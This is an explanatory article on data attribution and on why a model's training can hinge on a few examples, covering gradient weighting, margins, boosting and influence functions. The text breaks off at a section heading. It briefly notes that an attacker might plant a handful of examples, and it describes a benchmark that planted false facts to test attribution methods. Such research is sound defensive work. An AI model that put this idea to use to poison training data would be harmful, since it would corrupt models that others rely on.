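# When Training Depends on a Few Influential Examples

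## What it means for training to depend on a few examples

Machine learning fits a model to data instead of having programmers write out its rules. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The data consists of training examples, each of which might be a labelled image, a document, a pair of answers with the better one marked, or a problem with a checkable answer. Some datasets hold a few thousand examples, while the text used to train a large language model runs to trillions of words. The examples in a dataset rarely contribute equally, and sometimes a small part of the data has most of the effect on the trained model. This affects how far the model can be trusted, because a result that depends on a handful of examples may disappear without them, and an attacker may need to plant only a handful. It might also help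 overseers, who could find and read the data behind a behaviour if there were little enough of it.

Two experiments on language models seem to disagree about how often training depends on a few examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on a single maths problem, and its score on a standard maths test rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ranked 25,000 training documents by how responsible each seemed for a model's habit, such as presenting both sides of every question. They then deleted the top quarter and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting a quarter at random.

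One problem out of 1,209 was enough, yet removing 6,250 documents picked out as the ones that mattered made little difference to the model. Both results can be true, because examples can be enough to produce an outcome without being necessary for it.

### How a model learns from examples

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

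The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In practice the computer takes a batch of B examples, works out the gradient g of each, and steps against the average:

new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. A training run is a long series of such steps. Each example's gradient has equal weight in the average, but gradients differ in length and direction, so some examples affect the model more than others.

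Language models are trained in several stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers released it with all of its training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Rosser and Lee also used this model family. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge.

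A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce more questions about capitals, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by applying the same next-token loss to example responses, so that the model learns to respond as they do. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Its loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

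Unlike all of these, reinforcement fine-tuning gives the model no text to imitate. In the version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each training example is just a problem and its correct answer. The model samples several answers to the problem, and an automatic check gives each answer, or rollout, a reward if it is correct. The gradient step then makes rewarded rollouts more probable. Wang and colleagues mostly used an RLVR algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same problem.

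The stages differ greatly in size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. For Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, Lambert gives about a million SFT examples but only about 10,000 problems for RLVR. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in all of Olmo 3's post-training, meaning everything after the base model, which is less than one percent of the pretraining text. What counts as "a few examples" therefore depends on the stage, since a thousand problems would be a tenth of Tülu 3's RLVR set, while a thousand documents would be a tiny fraction of any model's pretraining data.

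### Sufficient, dominant, necessary

People who say that training "depends on" a few examples may mean any of three things about how a small subset of the training set relates to some result of training, such as a test score or a learned behavior. The subset is *sufficient* if training on it alone gives the same result as training on the full set. It is *necessary* if removing it from the full set changes the result. It is *dominant* if it supplies most of the training signal. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

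Sufficiency and necessity are claims about other models, which one would have to train on different data. Dominance is more like a claim about the run that took place, namely that a few examples account for a large share of all the examples' effect on the model. The usual measure of an example's effect is either the size of its gradient or its influence, which is how much the model's behaviour would change if one removed the example or gave it more weight. Methods that estimate influence are called data attribution, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the field in much these terms.

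The direct test of whether training needs the suspected examples is to delete them, train again, and compare the result with a run that lost the same number of random examples. The random comparison matters because, if the number of passes over the data stays fixed, a smaller dataset also means fewer gradient steps, as *LoRIF* (2026) points out about its own deletion experiments. Some of the damage would therefore follow from any deletion. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data will differ somewhat. That noise can easily hide the effect of deleting a single example.

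Sufficiency needs a similar qualification. Wang and colleagues duplicated their one problem to fill a batch of 128 and trained on it for many steps. Their result means that the model needed no second problem, but not that seeing the first one once would have been enough.

The three properties are easiest to tell apart in a dataset with near-copies. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand near-copies of one example and nothing else that teaches the same thing. Any one copy is sufficient for that lesson, provided the model trains on it as often as it would have trained on all the copies together. No single copy is necessary, because the other 999 remain, and none is dominant, because each carries about a thousandth of the signal for the lesson. As a group, the thousand copies are sufficient, necessary and dominant.

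Scores for single examples can be misleading when several examples teach the same thing. Influence functions, a widely used attribution method, split the credit among redundant examples. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that a hundred examples of an essential fact could therefore each rank below one example of something unique and less important. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that text records with near-duplicates in the training set influenced the model's prediction of themselves less than unique records did, and that several other records influenced those predictions about as much. Yet the model reproduced the duplicated records far more faithfully, with an average overlap score of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. A search for the one record responsible would therefore have found weaker evidence where the model had memorised more.

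The sum of such scores can be lower or higher than the examples' combined effect, depending on whether the examples start in the training set or outside it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of its members' effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which two near-duplicates each look highly influential but adding both does about as much as adding one, so the sum is too high. When a training set has no copies of an example, adding the first has a large effect and adding more has almost none. Deleting one of a thousand copies also has almost no effect, though deleting all of them would have a large one.

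Unlike a document that has near-copies, the only document in a dataset that states a fact is necessary for the model to know that fact. Yet it hardly dominates the training run as a whole, where it is one document among millions. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a similar experiment. The researchers planted false statements in the training data, such as that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada rather than Italy. For each false statement, they removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Removals guided by data attribution reduced the false answers more than removals guided by simpler baselines did. A behaviour as narrow as repeating one false fact can evidently depend on about ten examples.

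A few examples can also dominate a training run without being necessary to it, which is perhaps less obvious. An example's weight in a run depends on what the model has already learned from the others. Suppose a model learns a lesson early from ten striking examples but could also have learned it from a hundred duller ones. Someone describing the run would credit the ten. But if the ten were removed, the loss on the hundred would stay high for longer, their gradients would stay larger, and the model might end up in much the same place.

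The two opening experiments only appear to conflict, because a subset can be sufficient without being necessary. If two subsets share no examples and each is sufficient, neither is necessary, as long as the extra data does no harm, because the other remains when one is removed. This is more or less the situation in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Of the fourteen problems for which they report separate single-problem runs, twelve raised the score by 28 points or more. The celebrated single problem was close to sufficient, but it had many substitutes. Rosser and Lee tested necessity, and for most habits the documents they removed also had substitutes. Neither experiment measured dominance.

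### Two measures of concentration

Dominance comes in degrees, so it needs a number. Give each of N examples a weight w that is zero or more, such as the length of its gradient or the size of its influence. The *top 1 percent share* is the part of the total weight that belongs to the highest-ranked 1 percent of examples. The *effective number of examples* is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

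(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

When all weights are equal this comes to N, and as one example outgrows the rest it falls towards 1.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 examples have weight 1 and the other 10 have weight 100. The total weight is 990 + 1,000 = 1,990. The ten heavy examples are the top 1 percent, and their share is 1,000 / 1,990, or about 50 percent. The squared weights sum to 990 + 100,000 = 100,990, so the effective number is 1,990² / 100,990, or about 39. If nearly all of the extra weight were on one example instead of ten, the top 1 percent share would barely change, but the effective number would drop to about 4.

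| Weights of 1,000 examples | Top 1 percent share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All of weight 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 990 of weight 1, 10 of weight 100 | 50% | 39 |
| 999 of weight 1, 1 of weight 1,000 | 50% | 4 |

The share is easier to understand, but it can be the same whether one example is heavy or ten are. The effective number differs between these cases because squaring makes the largest weights count for most. An effective number of 39 means that the weights are as uneven, by this measure, as if 39 examples shared all the weight equally and the others had none. It does not mean that one could keep 39 examples and discard the rest. In the second row of the table, the 990 light examples still hold half of the total weight.

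Versions of both measures appear in the literature. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed the top 1 percent share for a model with 22 billion parameters. They counted only positive influence, since an example can also make a behaviour less likely, and they called the result a very crude measure. For the tokens inside a single training sequence, they used a ratio equal to one over the square root of the effective number. They marked a sequence as spurious when the ratio exceeded two thirds, which corresponds to an effective number below 2.25, or influence that comes from two or three words.

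A small percentage of the data can also account for a large share of the influence and still include many examples. One percent of Wang and colleagues' 1,209 problems is twelve problems, which a person could read quickly, but one percent of Olmo 3's SFT data is 21,000 examples.

### Concentrated with respect to what

Weights of this kind are always relative to some outcome. *Concept Influence* (2026) formally defines an influence score as a function of a training example and a behaviour of interest. So we cannot say whether a training run is concentrated without specifying the outcome.

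With rare facts, the effective number of examples can vary widely for the same model and data, depending on what is measured. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 facts, each stated once, and a test has one question about each. The effective number is 1 for any single question, because one example has all the influence, but 1,000 for average accuracy on the test, because each example has a thousandth of the influence.

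In the real models that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1 percent of sequences supplied 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on which piece of the model's output they asked about. Rosser and Lee's deletions failed with one clear exception, the habit of refusing harmful requests. Removing the documents that ranked highest for refusal reduced it more than random deletion did. Influence within the same fine-tuning data was thus fairly concentrated for refusal and spread out for most of the other habits they examined.

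Training can depend on a few examples in each step without depending on a few over the whole run. Suppose one example in every batch of 100 has an enormous gradient, but it is a different example each time. Each step then has an effective number near 1, but after 10,000 steps, 10,000 different examples have each dominated one step, so the run as a whole is not concentrated in a handful of them. A run can also be concentrated in a small group of examples when no single step is, if the same group has slightly more influence than the others in step after step.

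Finally, an example's influence can be measured in a single training run or averaged over many possible runs. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, observes that data from later in training has more influence on the finished model. An example that happened to come last may therefore have a large influence on one model, even though its average influence over many runs with reshuffled data may be ordinary. An investigator who wants to explain one deployed model needs the example's influence in the run that produced it, while someone deciding what to put in the next dataset probably needs the average.

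## Why gradient descent gives some examples more weight than others

How far an example moves the model in a gradient step depends largely on the length of its gradient. That length depends on how wrong the model is about the example and how strongly the model's output for it responds to changes in the parameters. Both change during training, so an example may matter a great deal early in a run and hardly at all later, or the reverse.

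### Weight follows error

A classifier gives each possible class k a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Cross-entropy loss is the usual name for the negative log probability that language models minimise. If c is the correct class, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). Raising z_k changes the logarithm of the sum at rate p_k. It changes −z_c at rate −1 if k is the correct class, and otherwise not at all. So the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

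p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the 0.7 belongs to the correct one, the slopes are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A gradient step then raises the correct score and lowers the other two, in proportion to how wrong each probability was. The same formula holds for a language model, with every token in its vocabulary as a class.

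To convert a gradient with respect to the scores into one with respect to the parameters, we multiply it by the Jacobian, a table of how much each score changes with each parameter. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) write an example's gradient as the Jacobian times the error, p − y. The label affects the gradient only through this error.

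Suppose a batch has 100 examples with equally large Jacobians. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 95 of them and 0.1 on the other five. The 95 have errors of 0.01 each, or 0.95 in total, and the five have errors of 0.9 each, or 4.5 in total. The five therefore hold about 83 percent of the weight, up from 5 percent before the model had learned anything, when all errors were equal.

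The formula does not distinguish between reasons for error. An example may keep a large error because it is hard, rare, mislabeled, or impossible to predict. Some methods for choosing training data rank examples by the length of this gradient, while GRPO weights problems by a rule that depends on how often the model's rollouts succeed.

### The limiting case: only the closest points count

For a simple enough model, such as a linear classifier, we can work out where this process ends. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Those weights define a flat boundary between the classes, and a correctly classified example's margin is its distance from that boundary.

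Once the classifier has every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by multiplying all its weights by a larger number, which leaves the boundary in place but makes every prediction more confident. So the overall scale s of the weights keeps growing. Under exponential loss, an example with margin m has a gradient proportional to exp(−s × m). Logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, gives nearly the same weight once s × m is large. Three examples with margins of 1, 1.5 and 2 show what the growth does:

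| Scale of the weights | Share of margin 1 | Share of margin 1.5 | Share of margin 2 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 1.01 |

The boundary is the same in every row. The closest example comes to dominate only because the exponential turns a fixed difference in margin into a growing ratio of weights.

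During training the boundary does move, and the closest examples determine where. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the classifier's direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose nearest examples, called support vectors, are as far away as possible. The idea of the proof is that, as the weights grow, only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute to the gradient. As these gradients add up, the initial weights become negligible. In the limit the weights are a combination of support vectors alone, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

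Here a small subset can be sufficient, dominant and necessary at once. Training on the support vectors alone gives the same limiting direction, and they supply nearly all of the late gradient. For almost every dataset, removing any one of them shifts the solution at least slightly, with exceptions such as datasets in which a support vector has an exact copy. However, there can be many support vectors. Soudry and colleagues show that there are usually no more of them than there are features, which is a tight limit for a million examples with ten features but no limit for a thousand examples with a million features.

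Convergence is also very slow. The scale grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps t, so if the support vectors have a margin of 1, an example's weight falls roughly as t to the power −m. Ignoring constant factors, the table's second row corresponds to about 150 steps and its third to about 22,000. By then the total gradient is tiny, so even the examples that supply 99 percent of it contribute very little in absolute terms.

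### What carries over to deep networks

The theorem assumes separable data, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth loss with an exponential tail, and it holds from any starting weights. Losses that fall off more slowly, as a power of the margin, do not lead to the maximum-margin solution. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues could prove the result only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. They observed similar behaviour in an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the data), the network made no training errors, yet its weights kept growing. Its error rate on new images fell from 12.4 percent at epoch 50 to 8.9 percent at epoch 4,000.

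Later proofs cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys these results. If the training loss becomes small enough, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of a margin problem. At such a point, the parameters are again a combination of gradients from the examples with the smallest margins. Every maximum-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but a point can satisfy them without being even a local maximum, just as the slope of the ground is zero at the top of a hill but also in other places. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including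 many with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They mostly use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of how large that parameter's gradients have been. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam also favours large margins if the learning rate decays fast enough, although it measures the parameters by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that with constant or slowly decaying rates, Adam maximises no single margin of the usual kind in deep linear networks, and the solution depends on where training started. The solution still satisfies the KKT conditions for a weighted margin, but the weights depend on the training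 run. Batch size also matters. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per batch ended closer to gradient descent's solution than to that of Adam on the full dataset. So the closest examples may still determine the outcome, but which examples are closest depends on the optimiser and the run.

All of these results assume that a model fits its training data perfectly and then trains for much longer. Pretraining on text doesn't meet these assumptions, because the same words can have many continuations, so the loss never approaches zero. Fine-tuning with many passes over a small dataset comes closer. The weighting by error doesn't depend on these assumptions and applies at every step of cross-entropy training.

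### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

Examples can also have long gradients because the model's output is unusually sensitive to the features they contain. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that such examples often come in pairs of groups whose gradients point in opposite directions. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset, and recorded the loss on each image. After a step, they picked out the images whose loss rose or fell the most and sorted them into groups by eye.

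One pair of groups was images of planes against a blue sky and images of other things against a blue sky. A large area of blue produces strong activations in the network from the start, long before it learns the finer features that distinguish a bird from a plane. Since most CIFAR-10 images with a blue sky show planes, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to treat sky as evidence for "plane". This lowers the loss on the planes but raises it on everything else in the sky, so the two groups' gradients are large and nearly opposite. Another pair was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. In a language model, one pair was passages where a colon is followed by "the" and passages where a colon is followed by a line break.

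At first, training balances the two groups. But as the network amplifies its useful features, it becomes more sensitive to small changes in how it uses the sky. A step that slightly overshoots the balance makes the network predict "plane" too readily, and the loss on the other sky images jumps. Those images now have large errors, so they dominate the next gradient, and the next step overshoots the other way. The losses of the two groups swing in opposite directions, by growing amounts. Because the groups are small, these swings barely affect the average loss until they are large enough to produce a spike. Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this explanation by giving the network a plain block of sky colour at successive steps, and its predictions swung towards and away from "plane" as expected.

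The images Rosenfeld and Risteski picked out also had much longer gradients than random images, so they would rank high on a measure of dominance based on length. But the gradients of opposing groups largely cancel. If one group pulls with a strength of 10 and its opposite with 9.9, they account for most of the total gradient length in a batch but contribute a net push of only 0.1. Removing both groups might change the average direction of training very little, whereas removing one would leave the other unopposed. The groups have no formal definition, and Rosenfeld and Risteski used an arbitrary cut-off of twenty images per group. They found the same pattern in several kinds of network and, less regularly, in training with batches of 128.

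### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

The swings are related to a limit on how sharply the loss can curve before gradient descent becomes unstable. Suppose the loss forms a valley with curvature λ across it. A step of size η multiplies the model's distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 190, the factor is −0.9, so the model crosses to the other side but gets slightly closer to the floor. With λ = 210, the factor is −1.1, and each crossing takes the model further away. The limit is λ = 2/η, which here is 200. The curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit and then hover there, which is called the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjectured that opposing outliers cause this behavior.

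Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (June 2026) asked which examples the model learns better in this regime in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a small network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks and tracked four groups of 50: typical images, images near the border between the classes, typical images with the wrong label, and atypical images, which they made by pushing ordinary images far away from the other class's average. When a run first reached the edge of stability, they split it into two copies. They kept the step size the same in one copy and halved it in the other, which doubled the limit on curvature and so took that copy out of the regime.

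The copy that stayed at the edge made faster progress on the atypical and the mislabelled images, and slower progress on the typical and borderline ones. This was under squared-error loss. To explain the pattern, Kwag and colleagues used a curvature-influence score for each group:

(g · v)² = |g|² × cos²θ

Here g is the gradient of the group's average loss, v is the unit vector in the direction of greatest curvature, and θ is the angle between them. A group scores high only if its gradient is both long and well aligned with v. A gradient of length 4 with cos²θ = 0.9 scores 14.4, while one of length 10 with cos²θ = 0.05 scores only 5.

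Each ingredient mattered. When the researchers pushed every atypical image the same distance but in its own random direction, the group's alignment collapsed, its score fell about tenfold, and its advantage largely disappeared, so the images had to be unusual in the same way. When the researchers switched to cross-entropy, the atypical images stayed aligned, but their gradients shrank as the network learned them, so only the mislabelled images, whose errors persisted, gained from the edge of stability.

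In unaltered data the link was weaker. Across all 10,000 training images, the correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with v rose from −0.11 before the edge of stability to 0.39 at the edge. The trade-off between groups also weakened as the number of classes grew. The experiments used small models and mostly full-batch training, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model. But they show that step size, which people normally choose for speed and stability, can change which examples a network learns.

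### Methods that concentrate weight on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately put more weight on the examples that a model gets wrong. The classic one is AdaBoost, which its inventors describe in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999). It trains a series of weak classifiers, each perhaps only a little better than chance, and combines their votes. All examples start with equal weight. After each round, if the latest classifier has a weighted error rate ε, the algorithm computes

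α = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε)

It then multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by exp(α) and of every other example by exp(−α), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gets two out of ten equally weighted examples wrong. Then ε is 0.2 and exp(α) is 2, so the weights of those two double and the other weights halve. After rescaling, the two hold 50 percent of the weight, up from 20. The misclassified examples always end up with half the weight, so the next classifier can do better than chance only by getting some of them right.

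This works well when the difficult examples have correct labels. But a good classifier should get a mislabelled example wrong, and AdaBoost raises the example's weight each time it does. The weight grows exponentially with the size of the mistake, so at a margin of −5, a confident error, it is about 148 times that of an example on the boundary. Logistic loss would give the same example only twice the weight of one on the boundary, because p − y cannot exceed 1. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this as the reason LogitBoost, a variant based on logistic loss, tolerates wrong labels much better.

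Even logistic loss can fail badly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) revisits a famous construction by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, in which an arbitrarily small fraction of wrong labels reduces a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%. It has four points, all with positive labels. One lies far from the boundary, and three lie very close to it, two of them at the same spot. Without noise, training can increase the classifier's weights until even the close points are safely on the right side. With a few flipped copies of the far point, larger weights also increase the loss on those copies, which limits how far the weights grow. The close points then keep small margins and large gradients. The single close point affects the boundary more than the pair does, because it lies further out along the second axis. The boundary tilts towards it and misclassifies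 the pair, which is half of the data.

Many later papers attributed the problem to the loss function or to boosting itself, but Mansour and colleagues argue that the linear model is responsible in this case. They proved that a boosting algorithm of the same general type learns the best possible predictor on this data, at any level of noise, if it builds decision trees or several other kinds of model instead. A tree can treat each location separately, so an error at the far point doesn't affect the close ones, and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones at each location.

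Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group of examples, such as images with unusual backgrounds, currently has the highest loss, which gives that group more weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that this fails on large networks without further changes, because they can fit every training example. The loss then vanishes in all groups, leaving no worst group to emphasise. With a stronger penalty on large network weights, or with early stopping, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Label noise is a separate problem, since a group with many wrong labels would keep a high loss and get more weight because of those errors.

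Reinforcement learning has a similar technique called prioritized replay. An agent stores its past experiences and trains more often on those where its prediction of future reward was furthest off. If a reward is partly random, the prediction error never goes away, and the agent may keep training on an experience after it can learn nothing more from it.

Ordinary cross-entropy training has a milder form of the same weakness. Liu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. At first the network learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled images, because the correct labels were in the majority and their gradients pointed in similar directions. As its errors on the correctly labelled images shrank, the wrong labels came to dominate the gradient, and the network eventually memorised them. Liu and colleagues proved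 that the same two phases occur even in a linear model.

### What limits the weight of one example

This order of events is one argument for early stopping. If training ends before the second phase, the model has learned mostly from correct labels, and its weights have not grown large enough for a few support vectors to dominate the gradient. However, the model may not yet have learned the rare but correct examples, which it also learns late.

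Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a chosen length, but its effect depends on whether it is applied to each example or to the batch average. Suppose a batch has 99 gradients of length 1 and one of length 100. Clipping each example's gradient to length 1 reduces the outlier's share of the total length from 50 percent to 1 percent. Clipping the average, which is more common and takes less computation, prevents an overly large step but leaves the outlier's share at 50 percent. Rosenfeld and Risteski tried a related method that moves every parameter whose gradient exceeds a threshold by a fixed amount. Together with a change to momentum, it matched Adam on CIFAR-10, and only 10 to 25 percent of the parameters exceeded the threshold at each step.

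Larger batches reduce an unusual example's share of the step it appears in, but not its share of the whole epoch, because they reduce every other example's share of a step equally. They also do not remove opposing outliers, which Rosenfeld and Risteski first found using the entire dataset as a single batch.

A more direct remedy is a loss that stops rising steeply when the model is badly wrong. If the loss is simply 1 − p, where p is the probability of the labelled class, its slope with respect to that class's score has size p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so the example gets about a hundredth of the weight. BrownBoost applies the same principle to boosting, in effect ignoring examples that it repeatedly misclassifies. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which this helped against random label noise.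 But a correctly labelled example of something rare also starts with a low probability, and a bounded loss gives it as little weight as a mislabelled one.

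## Influence functions and how unequal measured influence is

The length of an example's gradient measures how much the example changes the model in a single step, but not how much the finished model depends on it, because the other examples might have produced nearly the same model without it. Influence functions estimate that dependence without retraining. They come from statistics, and in linear regression we can check them against the exact answer.

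### Deleting a point from a regression

Take a line through the origin, y = βx, and fit it by least squares to ten points. Nine of them lie at x = 1, y = 1, and one lies at x = 10, y = 0. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

β = 9 / (9 + 100) = 0.083

Without the last point the slope is 9 / 9 = 1, so one point in ten has pulled the line almost flat.

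A point's leverage h measures how strongly its position lets it pull the line towards itself. For a line through the origin, h is the point's own x² divided by the sum of x² over all points. The outlier has a leverage of 100 / 109, or 0.92, and each of the others has 0.009. Leverage alone does not change the slope. A point at x = 10, y = 10 would have the same leverage, but deleting it would make no difference, since it lies on the line that the other nine determine. The effect also depends on the residual e, which is the gap between y and the line's prediction. When we delete a point, the slope changes by exactly

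−(x × e / sum of x²) × 1 / (1 − h)

For the outlier, e is −0.83. The first factor comes to 0.076 and the second to 12.1, which gives the true change of 0.92.

An influence function keeps only the first factor. It is a first-order estimate, so it measures how the slope responds to a tiny cut in the point's weight and assumes the same rate of change all the way to zero weight. Here the response speeds up as the weight falls. With half its weight, the outlier still lowers the slope to 0.15, and with a tenth of its weight, to 0.47. Most of the change comes as the weight nears zero, and the first-order estimate misses it.

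| Deleted point | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Exact change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlier at x = 10 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.917 |
| One of the nine at x = 1 | 0.009 | −0.0084 | −0.0085 |

The estimate is nearly perfect for the ordinary points but wrong by a factor of twelve for the outlier, which has the most influence. It still ranks the outlier first but makes influence look much more evenly spread than it is. The estimated changes give the outlier 50 percent of the total influence and an effective number of examples of 3.6, while the exact changes give 92 percent and 1.2.

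Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, corrected this error for logistic regression by restoring the missing factor, with a generalised leverage in the role of h. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples from datasets of images, emails and sounds, refitted the model, and compared the true effects with the estimates. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled ones were close to the true values. The difference was small when examples far outnumbered parameters and grew as the dataset shrank, because each example then supplied more of the information that constrained the parameters.

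Rescaling corrects the estimate for one point but not for a group, because it adds up single-point effects. Suppose the outlier has an exact copy. The slope is then 9 / 209, or 0.043, and deleting either copy raises it only to 0.083. Adding the two exact single-point effects predicts an increase of 0.08, but deleting both copies raises the slope by 0.96. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof that their method is accurate doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that different examples pull in directions that overlap little, and copies pull in the same direction.

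### The general formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts from a model whose parameters θ minimise the average training loss R(θ). Give one example z a little extra weight ε, and the minimum moves by some amount Δ. At the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero:

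∇R(θ + Δ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

At the old minimum, ∇R(θ) was zero. For a small move, ∇R(θ + Δ) is therefore about H × Δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The example's own gradient also changes slightly, but that change is the product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. (In the regression, this dropped term is where the factor 1 / (1 − h) went missing.) Solving for the move gives

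Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing one of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on a particular test example, we multiply the move by the gradient of that example's loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

If the result is positive, removal would raise the test loss, so the example was helping.

The training gradient, on the right, gives more influence to examples the model still gets wrong, for the reasons in the previous section. The test gradient, on the left, picks out the parameter changes that affect the behaviour in question. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists those changes. In a direction where the average loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, so one example's gradient moves them little. Where the curvature is a hundred times smaller, the same gradient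 moves the minimum a hundred times as far.

Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation for a model that tells handwritten ones from sevens. Every training image of a seven then seemed to help the model recognise a given test image of a seven, but many of them hurt, because they looked so different from the test image that they made it seem less like a seven.

The formula can show that influence is extremely concentrated in a few examples. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The original data had 24 children, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The model's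 weights did not show the problem as clearly, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Hardly any other patient affected that feature's weight, so the four children largely determined it.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects Koh and Liang measured by removing single examples and retraining. Neural networks violate the derivation's assumptions, since training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With damping, Koh and Liang's estimates for a small convolutional network had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from the trained network instead of from scratch.

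### Adding up the steps of a run

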